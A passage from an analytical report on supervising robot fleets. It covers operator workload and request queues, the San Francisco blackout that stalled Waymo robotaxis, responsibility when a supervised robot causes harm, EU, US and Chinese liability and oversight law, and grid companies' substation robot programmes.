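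The commander became overloaded when individual robots needed attention again. Overload rose in the first minutes of the visitors' session as the commander tried to free blocked vehicles and launch more. The longest spell lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came later, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. Over that two-hour shift, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100.

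IEEE Spectrum's report that people can manage more than 100 vehicles "single-handedly" applies only to giving the robots their tasks. Other team members watched the robots in the field, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on commands. Both commanders had helped develop the system and spent hours each week using its interface. The workload figures are also incomplete because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers used an average from another model for visual workload, which one commander rated the heaviest part of the job.

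The researchers never recorded a commander with too little to do, so the results don't measure vigilance loss, the problem most infrastructure supervisors will have. The exercise also allowed for many robots dropping out during missions, but a waterworks could not accept one robot in ninety turning the wrong valve.

Other field trials had mixed results. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the programme's second team, which set out to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in a separate underground DARPA contest, which also had one supervisor per team. That team had planned for very little human involvement, but its robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location of an object, so it gave the supervisor more ways to step in. The supervisor's workload then grew substantially with the size of the fleet, until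 small software changes reduced it.

### When requests form a queue

A team of supervisors can fail even if each member is skilled and attentive. Suppose 300 robots each send a request for help after an hour of work, and eight supervisors each answer one request a minute. The team receives about five requests a minute and can answer eight. If requests arrive at random, about one in six waits, and the average wait across all requests is a few seconds.

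Suppose an event makes each robot send a request after six minutes of work. The team still answers only eight requests a minute, so it takes 300 / 8 = 37.5 minutes to answer all 300 robots once. Each robot works for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 31.5, or 84% of the time.

| Work between requests | Requests per minute if nobody waited | Time between answers for each robot | Share of time standing still |
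|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4.9 | 61 minutes | Under 2% |
| 30 minutes | 9.7 | 37.5 minutes | 20% |
| 12 minutes | 23.1 | 37.5 minutes | 68% |
| 6 minutes | 42.9 | 37.5 minutes | 84% |

The fan-out formula leads to the same conclusion. If each robot makes one request an hour, a supervisor can handle 60 / 1 + 1 = 61 robots, so eight supervisors can handle 488, well above the fleet of 300. If each robot makes a request every six minutes, a supervisor can handle seven robots and the team can handle 56, less than a fifth of the fleet. Keeping all 300 working would then take 43 supervisors answering requests without pause, or 61 if each is busy 70% of the time.

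Some robots need an answer more urgently than others. If all 300 ask at the same moment and the team answers in random order, the average robot waits about 19 minutes. If ten of them are blocking an ambulance route and software puts those first, all ten get an answer within two minutes. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a tool for remote driving centres that identifies which vehicles probably need an operator and explains their situation. The tool can help only if the vehicles' messages show what makes a case urgent.

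Someone also has to watch the queue. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that one person cannot oversee a whole fleet while helping a single vehicle, because each job requires a different picture of the situation. It therefore gives fleet oversight to a manager and has each remote operator deal with one vehicle at a time. In the example, if one of the eight supervisors watched the queue instead of handling requests, the other seven would be busy 70% of the time on a normal day, so the site should probably hire a ninth.

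Robots can also decide whether to queue for the operator's help. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), each robot weighs the drawbacks of waiting against the consequences of failing if it tries alone. This suits a robot that might get stuck in mud, but a robot that needs permission to close a hospital's valve must wait for it, however long the queue is.

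### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco power cut that stalled Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025 shows how such a queue forms. A substation fire caused the outage. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city's total, had no power. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They mostly kept moving in the first hours, but requests piled up towards the evening, so the assistants answered more slowly and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes.

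SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, summarised the consequences after a City Hall hearing on 2 March 2026. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops rather than vehicles. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to its state regulator, and a spokesperson said that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, an average of about two stops per car.

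The city could not get through to the company either. Its emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo paused its service that evening, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in batches. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

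At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and said they had not stopped sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic.

The mechanism is the same as in the queue of 300 robots. On an ordinary day, cars meet confusing junctions at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet. During the outage, hundreds of cars needed help with the same problem on the same afternoon. Any staffing level based on the average number of requests would have been wrong that day, because the average came from days when the cars' problems were unrelated.

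According to Waymo, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. It is hard to say how busy they normally are, because all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

A rough calculation suggests that the total workload was not the main problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have taken 117 staff hours. Spread evenly from one o'clock to eleven, that is work for about twelve people. But the requests came in a spike, other cities needed the same staff, and some checks may have taken longer than a minute.

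Poor handling of the queue may have made the spike worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause delays to grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Images from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front of a jam is fortieth in the queue, answering the cars behind it first does not clear the road.

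Waymo has since updated its software so that cars receive information about regional outages and cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also given its emergency-hotline dispatchers more training and set up a way of prioritising problems, and says it now keeps a line to the city open during large events. According to KTVU, Sam Cooper, a Waymo programme manager for incident response, admitted that "we did not perform well". At the hearing, however, Waymo's representatives declined to state the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when they would have more capacity. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* that in January the company had withheld the number of stalled cars from state regulators as a trade secret.

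### More autonomy or more staff

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. The company said it had added the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that the cars could already cross intersections with dark traffic signals. On this view, the blackout was an argument for more autonomy rather than a larger team, which would only have responded faster to unnecessary requests.

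The queue example partly supports this. With 300 robots each asking a question every six minutes, doubling the team from eight to sixteen cuts the share of time the robots stand still from 84% to 68%. Software that lets the robots resolve half their questions themselves has the same effect without extra staff on standby. If they can resolve nine in ten, each robot asks once an hour again and the queue disappears. Achieving that with staff alone would take dozens of extra supervisors for an event that may happen once a year.

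Whether the checks were unnecessary depends on how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did, a figure Waymo's published account does not include. If assistants almost always confirmed the car's own choice, removing the checks would add little risk. If removing them caused one extra serious error per 10,000 crossings, the expected number over 7,000 crossings would be 0.7. At one per 1,000, it would be seven. Every car runs the same software, so a mistake about one type of junction would recur at every such junction in the city.

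The software update also addresses outages, a problem engineers now know about, but the next surge in requests for help may have a different cause. Koopman asked in Fortune what would have happened in an earthquake. Smith suggests that an emergency could cut the wireless link, leaving the cars without remote help. Greater autonomy would then be useful only if it covered the situation the cars were in. Otherwise, they need a fallback that doesn't depend on a remote response, and stopping in a traffic lane is a poor one.

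Some of the failures on 20 December were in work that people have to do, such as answering an emergency hotline, towing stranded vehicles and deciding when to suspend the service, and had little to do with how the cars drove. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, the city legislator who called the hearing, compared the 30 seconds that a new state law allows for a response with the roughly 50 minutes that city staff had waited. Mahmood wanted Waymo to hire more people and be able to add staff quickly in an emergency. That is the right answer for these jobs, and Mahmood referred to commitments the company had already made to expand its staff.

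Koopman considered the blackout an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Suspending service early is a third remedy, and it requires neither better software nor more supervisors. In the example, eight supervisors can keep 56 robots working when each robot asks for help every six minutes. If the site parks the other 244 early, while the supervisors can still help any that get stuck, the remaining 56 get prompt answers and can do the most important work.

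Parking robots early has a drawback, because a utility most wants them during an outage or flood. Requests for remote help would surge during the blackout the robots were sent to deal with, so a grid operator cannot design its fleet on the assumption that remote staff will be free. The operator therefore has to rank the robots' jobs in advance and set a trigger for parking robots with lower-ranked jobs. A suitable trigger might be an average wait for help of more than two minutes, which a fleet manager can see long before stationary robots fill the streets or corridors.

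Before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A utility can run a simple version by having every robot send a practice request at the same moment and timing the answers. With 300 robots, eight supervisors and one minute per answer, the last robot should get its answer after 38 minutes. If it takes an hour, the supervisors are losing time between requests, and the site can look for the cause before a real emergency.

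## Who is answerable when a supervised robot causes harm

Even a supervisor with a short queue will sometimes approve a wrong action. If someone is hurt as a result, investigators can identify who approved it, but that person may have had little chance of preventing the harm. Philosophers have argued about such cases for two decades, and the EU is now changing many of the laws that apply to them.

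### One wrong approval after 200 right ones

Suppose an engineer at the waterworks has to approve every valve closure, and the robot's first 200 proposals were correct. Proposal 201 is the earlier case of the contractor's misplaced tag. The robot proposes to close valve 14, which feeds the sprinkler, but it is standing at valve 15, which feeds the dialysis clinic. The engineer's screen shows a sharp picture of the tag and, in small type at the bottom, the robot's position, six metres from where the site survey puts valve 14. The engineer approves after four seconds, the clinic loses its water, and a patient is injured when the treatment is interrupted.

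A run of 200 correct proposals is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A robot that is wrong 1% of the time would get 200 in a row right about 13% of the time. At 95% confidence, the run rules out only error rates above about 1.5%. But by the end of the run, approval had become routine, as it tends to when errors are rare.

The engineer was the last of several people whose choices led to the injury. The contractor hung the tag, a manager decided that one person's approval was enough, and a designer put the decisive fact in small type. The robot's developer built a system that identified valves only by their tags.

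### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that this condition no longer holds for learning machines, because their behaviour depends on what they have learned as well as on what their makers wrote. In his view, it is unjust to blame the maker or the operator for an action that neither could predict or control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

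The valve case fits this argument only partly. The developer could not have predicted this particular mistake, and the engineer did not know about the tag. But people who work on large sites know that tags sometimes end up in the wrong place, so this type of mistake was foreseeable. Someone can be at fault for failing to guard against a foreseeable type of mistake even if they could not have predicted the particular one.

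Matthias's argument is stronger if the tag was correct and the model turned the wrong wheel for no reason anyone can find. Even then, people chose to let the robot operate valves that serve a clinic. Bounded autonomy narrows the responsibility gap because whoever sets the robot's limits can be asked to justify them.

The law can also make a company pay without proof that it could have controlled the machine. This compensates the patient but does not show that anyone acted wrongly. The legal philosopher John Danaher calls the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which people look for someone to punish, find no suitable candidate, and may then punish the wrong person.

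### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

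One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel had gone out, so operators believed that a relief valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the control system had ordered the valve to close, and the valve had stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

A later case shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak safety assessments and for failing to guard against complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised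 probation.

Vasquez's conduct contributed to the death, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. The idea of a crumple zone is a warning that blame tends to move towards the operator, but it doesn't measure how much blame the operator deserves. The engineer at the waterworks could likewise have read the line of small type.

Accident investigators often use a substitution test to separate an individual's error from a flaw in the oversight arrangement. They ask whether other competent people in the same position would have done the same. A site with a training simulator can run the test directly by placing the misleading request among ordinary ones and sending them all to ten other engineers who do not know it is there. If eight approve it, replacing the engineer who approved the original will not prevent the next accident, and the blame belongs mainly with whoever designed the arrangement.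 If only one approves it, the original engineer is more likely to be at fault.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) what would have to be true for people to remain responsible. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
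- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The waterworks fails the tracking condition. The manager required approval so that vulnerable customers would stay supplied, but the robot's behaviour depended on a plastic tag, regardless of which customer the pipe served. If the robot had stopped when the tag didn't match the survey, its behaviour would have followed the manager's reason.

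Tracing depends on what people knew. Nobody had told the engineer that the robot identified valves by tag alone, so the engineer did not understand the system well enough to meet the condition. The manager meets it if the developer explained this weakness and the manager accepted it. If nobody at the waterworks knew, the harm traces back to the developer.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A robot that closes sprinkler valves without asking can meet both if a well-informed manager set its limits and it stops when its sources disagree. The robot in the example had an approver but met neither condition at the moment of approval, so under this account an approval step does not by itself give anyone control.

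However, the conditions are hard to measure. People at one company can have conflicting reasons, such as keeping the clinic supplied and saving water, and the account gives no way to decide which should prevail. A company could also appear to satisfy tracing by making a manager sign a statement of understanding.

| Account | What it asks | Answer in the valve case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Could anyone have known and controlled what the machine would do? | Nobody could predict the exact error, but several people could have foreseen its type. |
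| Moral crumple zone | Is blame falling on the person nearest to the accident? | Probably, unless most other engineers would have caught the error. |
| Meaningful human control | Did the system follow people's reasons, and did someone understand it? | It followed the tag, and the engineer did not know that. |

### Assigning responsibility by contract and rule

A practical reply is that organisations can decide beforehand who is responsible. A ship's captain answers for the ship even while asleep, and a utility could similarly name an accountable manager for each robot. Its contracts could also divide the costs of an accident. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*, a law-firm article on robots in the EU, recommends contracts that set out each company's role, its duty to provide updates, access to logs, liability and recourse, all matched to the companies' insurance.

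This reply works well for one part of the problem. After an accident, everybody knows who must explain it and which insurer to call.

It works less well for the patient, who signed no contract with the robot's developer. A clause that limits the developer's liability to the waterworks does not bind the patient, whose rights come from general law.

Contracts can also put the cost of an accident on a party that cannot prevent it cheaply. Suppose software that compares tags with the survey would cost the developer 20,000 euros to build. Having the waterworks' engineer spend an extra minute on each of 5,000 approvals a year instead would cost about 8,300 euros a year at 100 euros an hour. The software would pay for itself within two and a half years, and fatigue would not affect its checks. But if the contract makes the waterworks bear every loss that follows an approval, the developer has little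 financial reason to build it.

A rule can also make an unfair assignment of responsibility official. If the site's rules make the engineer "fully responsible" for each approval, they create a moral crumple zone. The comparison with a captain holds only because a captain can refuse to sail, change course and discipline the crew. Assigning responsibility to someone is fair to the extent that they have comparable powers. The engineer would need enough time, an independent view of the valve and the right to refuse without penalty.

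### What the record has to contain

Nobody can apply any of these tests without knowing what happened. The authorisation layer logs which commands it released, but a decision record also has to show what the people involved knew and how much freedom they had.

| Question | Entry for proposal 201 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits? | Rule version 12, signed by the operations manager on 3 March. One approval is enough for any valve not listed as critical. | Whether the manager accepted a known weakness |
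| What did the robot propose? | Close valve 14 over three minutes, software version 4.2 | Whether the robot then did something else |
| On what evidence? | Image of the tag, confidence 99.99%, position six metres from the surveyed one | Whether the system already held the information that would have exposed the error |
| Who approved it? | The duty engineer, trained on version 4.0 | Whether the approver understood the current system |
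| How long did they have? | Six minutes allowed, four seconds used, 11 other requests waiting | Whether haste was a choice or a condition of the job |

The evidence entry should preserve the screen as the engineer saw it, because the display may have cut off a position that the database recorded correctly. The site should also log changes to the tags and the survey, or the record will not show the contractor's mistake.

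The last row of the table can count for or against the engineer. A four-second approval looks careless on its own, but less so with 11 requests waiting. If every engineer on the site takes about five seconds, the manager had months of evidence that the approvals were not real checks. If a site punishes short approval times, its staff will learn to leave the window open for half a minute before they click. It is better to use the times to find overloaded shifts and weak displays.

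In an example from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), published by Social Europe, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed, so the driver and the safety representative cannot establish the cause.

The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has three years from learning of the damage to bring a claim, within an overall limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A site that deletes its logs after six months may have none left when a claim arrives. Storing 5,000 records a year for ten years, at 5 megabytes each, takes only about 250 gigabytes.

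### What EU law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Displaying the decisive fact in small type would be hard to defend under this article. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

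A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so neither article establishes who compensates the patient.

The duties are also not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

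| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties start for high-risk uses, including those in critical infrastructure. |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products. Equivalent duties for machinery must apply by this date. |
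| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems that public authorities use must comply. |

The Omnibus lets a company keep selling a type and model of system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the start date and does not change the design significantly. A robot model launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Its maker will probably want to update the learned model in that time, and would lose the exemption if the update counted as a significant design change.

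### When a robot counts as high-risk

A robot can fall under the high-risk rules in two ways. It can fall under the rules for products, such as lifts and medical devices, that need an independent safety assessment. It can also fall under the rules for listed uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

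The Omnibus clarified that AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that a company uses only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would create such a danger. This narrows the definition for scheduling software, as law firms say, but the change is much smaller for a robot that can injure someone, because AI whose failure would endanger people still qualifies.

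The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding, are considerably narrower for infrastructure. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be one that its government has formally designated as critical. The Commission published them in May, before the Omnibus became law. Applied to robots, the two texts suggest the following:

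| Robot | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect problems | Not high-risk. The draft uses this example. |
| A drone control system that protects the perimeter of a designated power company's site | High-risk. The draft uses this example too. |
| A robot that closes valves to stop floods at a designated waterworks | Probably high-risk, since it acts to limit physical damage |
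| The same robot at a small waterworks without a designation | Outside the infrastructure route, but possibly covered as machinery |
| A robot that closes valves only for routine maintenance | Unclear |

The last row is the valve case. The robot does nothing to protect the pipes, which counts against classifying it as high-risk under the draft guidelines. But its failure endangered a patient, which counts towards a high-risk classification under the amended Act. A regulation outranks guidelines, so the waterworks would be unwise to rely on the draft.

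The draft leaves other issues unresolved. It lists AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but lists very similar software as not high-risk when an operator checks the result. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A robot behind an independent safety filter, the arrangement safety engineers prefer, is therefore less likely to be high-risk. If it is not classed as high-risk, its owner has no duty under Article 26 to train its supervisors. That makes sense for collisions, which the filter prevents, but less sense for turning the wrong valve, which the filter permits.

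A supplier may not know whether its customer is a designated operator, and the customer does not have to reveal it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the customer can instead use its procurement documents to require a system that meets the high-risk rules. A small waterworks could do the same voluntarily.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

Most robots are machinery under EU law, though cars and drones mainly come under separate vehicle and aviation rules. Until this year, a robot with an AI safety component could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a typical example of such a component, a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different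 list in the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Infrastructure robots are a partial exception because the limit covers only AI that is high-risk by the product route. A robot that also serves as a safety component in a designated waterworks is still high-risk by the infrastructure route, and the AI Act's duties apply to that use from 2 December 2027. The same robot in a furniture factory would fall only under the Machinery Regulation.

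This difference matters for supervisors. The Omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that the Machinery Regulation has to reflect, including human oversight, logging, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The list omits Article 26, which includes the duty to appoint trained overseers with real authority. Any such duty on the factory would have to come from workplace safety law, while the designated waterworks would have it under the AI Act.

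Industry argues that the change would remove duplicate assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of the safety component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presents the end of overlapping machinery rules as one of the main results.

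The ETUC calls the result a two-year limbo. It argues, correctly, that the AI Act already let companies combine their assessments, since manufacturers could include AI risks in their existing safety procedures. It also points out that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over. The ETUC wants the Commission to act well before the deadline, with unions taking part.

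Part of the limbo comes from a delay that has little to do with the move. High-risk AI in all regulated products now has until August 2028 instead of August 2027, so machinery would have had no binding AI Act duties before August 2028 even if it had stayed on the old list. A gap specific to machinery will open only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. EUROGIP similarly concludes that the move's effect depends on what the Commission writes.

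The ETUC also states that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is true for data quality and bias but too broad for oversight. From 20 January 2027 the Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a supervisor and lets them stop the machine or move it to a safe position. It will also require software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. That record is meant to let authorities check compliance, so the forklift driver in the ETUC's example would not automatically get to see it.

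### Who pays the injured person

The Product Liability Directive is the most important EU law for the patient. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. The patient has to show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

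A patient without inside access to a learned model can hardly prove that it is defective. Courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it does not. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep the decision record. They also stay liable for defects that arise from their software updates or from missing safety updates.

The Directive also provides that if a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to the engineer's approval if the patient can show that a robot relying on a tag over its own position is defective.

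Only natural persons can claim under these rules, so the clinic cannot use them to recover its lost income, and the waterworks cannot claim for its flooded equipment. A robot that the waterworks bought last year stays under the 1985 rules. The waterworks may legally become the manufacturer if it substantially retrains the robot's model.

Some countries will also be late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft law, although the government expected to meet the deadline. In October, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

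A claim that the waterworks supervised its robot badly, by contrast, depends on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

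Italy has acted on its own. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and lets victims sue the liability insurer directly. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* also describes a new crime of omitting mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI where this endangers life or safety. Both companies and individuals can be liable for this offence, but it will probably have limited use until the EU's high-risk duties become mandatory.

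### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, which Sharma and Pursiainen cite, is a poor guide to current policy. It governed AI in national security agencies and set no rules for private utilities' robots. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it and ordered a review of all agency actions taken under that order.

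In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 for civilian agencies, replacing one from 2024. The memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure or the movements of robots that could seriously injure people. Agencies must test such systems before use, train their operators, monitor the results and provide human oversight. These rules would apply to a federally owned dam but not to a private power company.

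Other rules for private operators vary by industry and state. The federal workplace safety agency has no robot-specific standard and relies on general duties. Grid reliability standards require certified people in the posts that run the main power grid in real time. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, making the manufacturer answerable for the car. Injured people otherwise rely on state liability law.

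China also lacks a single AI law, but its general law is more specific than America's about who is liable for dangerous work. Under Article 1240 of the Civil Code, an operator that causes harm through high-voltage work is liable without proof of fault, unless the victim intended the harm or an event beyond anyone's control caused it. A grid company whose robot injured a passer-by during such work would therefore have to compensate them, no matter who approved the robot's action.

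The Civil Code also makes employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work. Employers can recover the money from an employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so recovery from the engineer would depend largely on how a court saw the engineer's four seconds. China's Work Safety Law names the head of an organisation as the first person responsible for safety, which moves responsibility up the hierarchy.

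Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but contain no detailed counterpart to Article 14.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to provide human oversight | AI Act, from December 2027 for infrastructure uses | Binding on federal agencies, with scattered rules for private operators | No detailed general duty for robots |
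| Who compensates an injured member of the public | The manufacturer without proof of fault, or the operator under national law | Manufacturer or operator under state law | The operator without proof of fault for high-voltage work |
| Protection for the supervisor | Duty to provide training, authority and support | Mostly the employer's policy | Employer can recover only for intent or gross negligence |

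The Chinese rule on employers limits the engineer's liability for a mistake, and the EU rule on training makes a mistake less likely. A utility can write both into its own contracts and staff rules, even where the law doesn't require them.

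## A worked design for a robot in a high-voltage substation

Fair staff rules help only if the site gives staff something they can sensibly approve. A high-voltage substation, where transformers change the voltage and breakers connect and disconnect lines, is a good setting for a design that combines these parts, because grid companies are already buying many robots for such sites.

### Grid companies' robot programmes

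State Grid, which runs the power network in 26 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. The budget was 6.8 billion yuan, or about 1 billion US dollars. Yang, in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*, traces the figures to an internal company plan that the Chinese news outlet Jiemian had seen. Jiemian's own report, by Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, divides the equipment budget by type of robot:

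| Robot | Number | Budget (yuan) | Cost of each (yuan) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations and lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Work on live lines |

Most of the machines would only observe, but about three-quarters of the equipment budget is for the 3,500 that would touch equipment. The other billion yuan is for research and training. Under the plan, robots would reach over 80% "penetration" in key regions by 2027, and operations would be mostly autonomous by 2030.

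Official estimates put the saving at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year per robot. A human inspector costs about 300,000, so each robot would have to do the work of roughly two inspectors or save money in some other way. The estimates also include 60% faster responses to faults. These estimates are forecasts from organisations with an interest in the programme.

Southern Power Grid, which covers five southern regions, is training robots in 15 skills for inspection and basic operations across six settings. Li Duanjiao, who runs a robotics laboratory there, told reporters that some had been in field tests since 2025, according to El Español's *China cambia las normas* (2026). In the Huangpu district of Guangzhou, humanoid and four-legged robots identified faults with over 90% accuracy and replaced over 80% of repetitive manual inspection, according to company figures in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*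 (林, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A single accuracy figure is hard to use because it combines missed faults with false alarms. According to the same article, robots have yet to master live-line work, complex repairs and sudden faults.

### The contest and the cabinet doors

In autumn 2026 Southern Power Grid held a contest for robots run by learned models. A simulated round cut the field from 93 teams to 15, who brought their robots to a training base in Dongguan. The three tasks were inspecting substation equipment, switching equipment off in an emergency, and testing for voltage before someone replaces a customer's electricity meter (朱, 2026, *2026年电力具身智能应用大赛复赛在东莞开赛*). A learned model had to produce the handling movements directly, and each robot had to complete the whole job by itself.

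Many of the teams failed at the cabinet doors. In *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026), Liang Shouyu, who heads the artificial intelligence research centre at Southern Power Grid's digital subsidiary, attributes these failures to weak decision-making over long sequences of steps. Liang says many robots on the market perform preprogrammed movements, but in a switching job the robot has to plan a route, reach the cabinet, open it, follow the procedure, operate the switch, press the button, close the door and return.

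Contestants in 林 (2026), *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*, gave another reason, which is that floor friction and equipment positions are ideal in a laboratory but vary on a real site. A robot that has planned correctly can still pull at a door from slightly the wrong angle.

In either case, small failure rates add up over a long job. If each of Liang's eight steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds 0.98⁸ = 85% of the time. If the door step succeeds only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 69%. A 99% success rate for the whole job requires about 99.87% at every step. Liang wants the reliability of key actions to approach 100%, and people in the industry told the same reporter that the technology was still in small trials.

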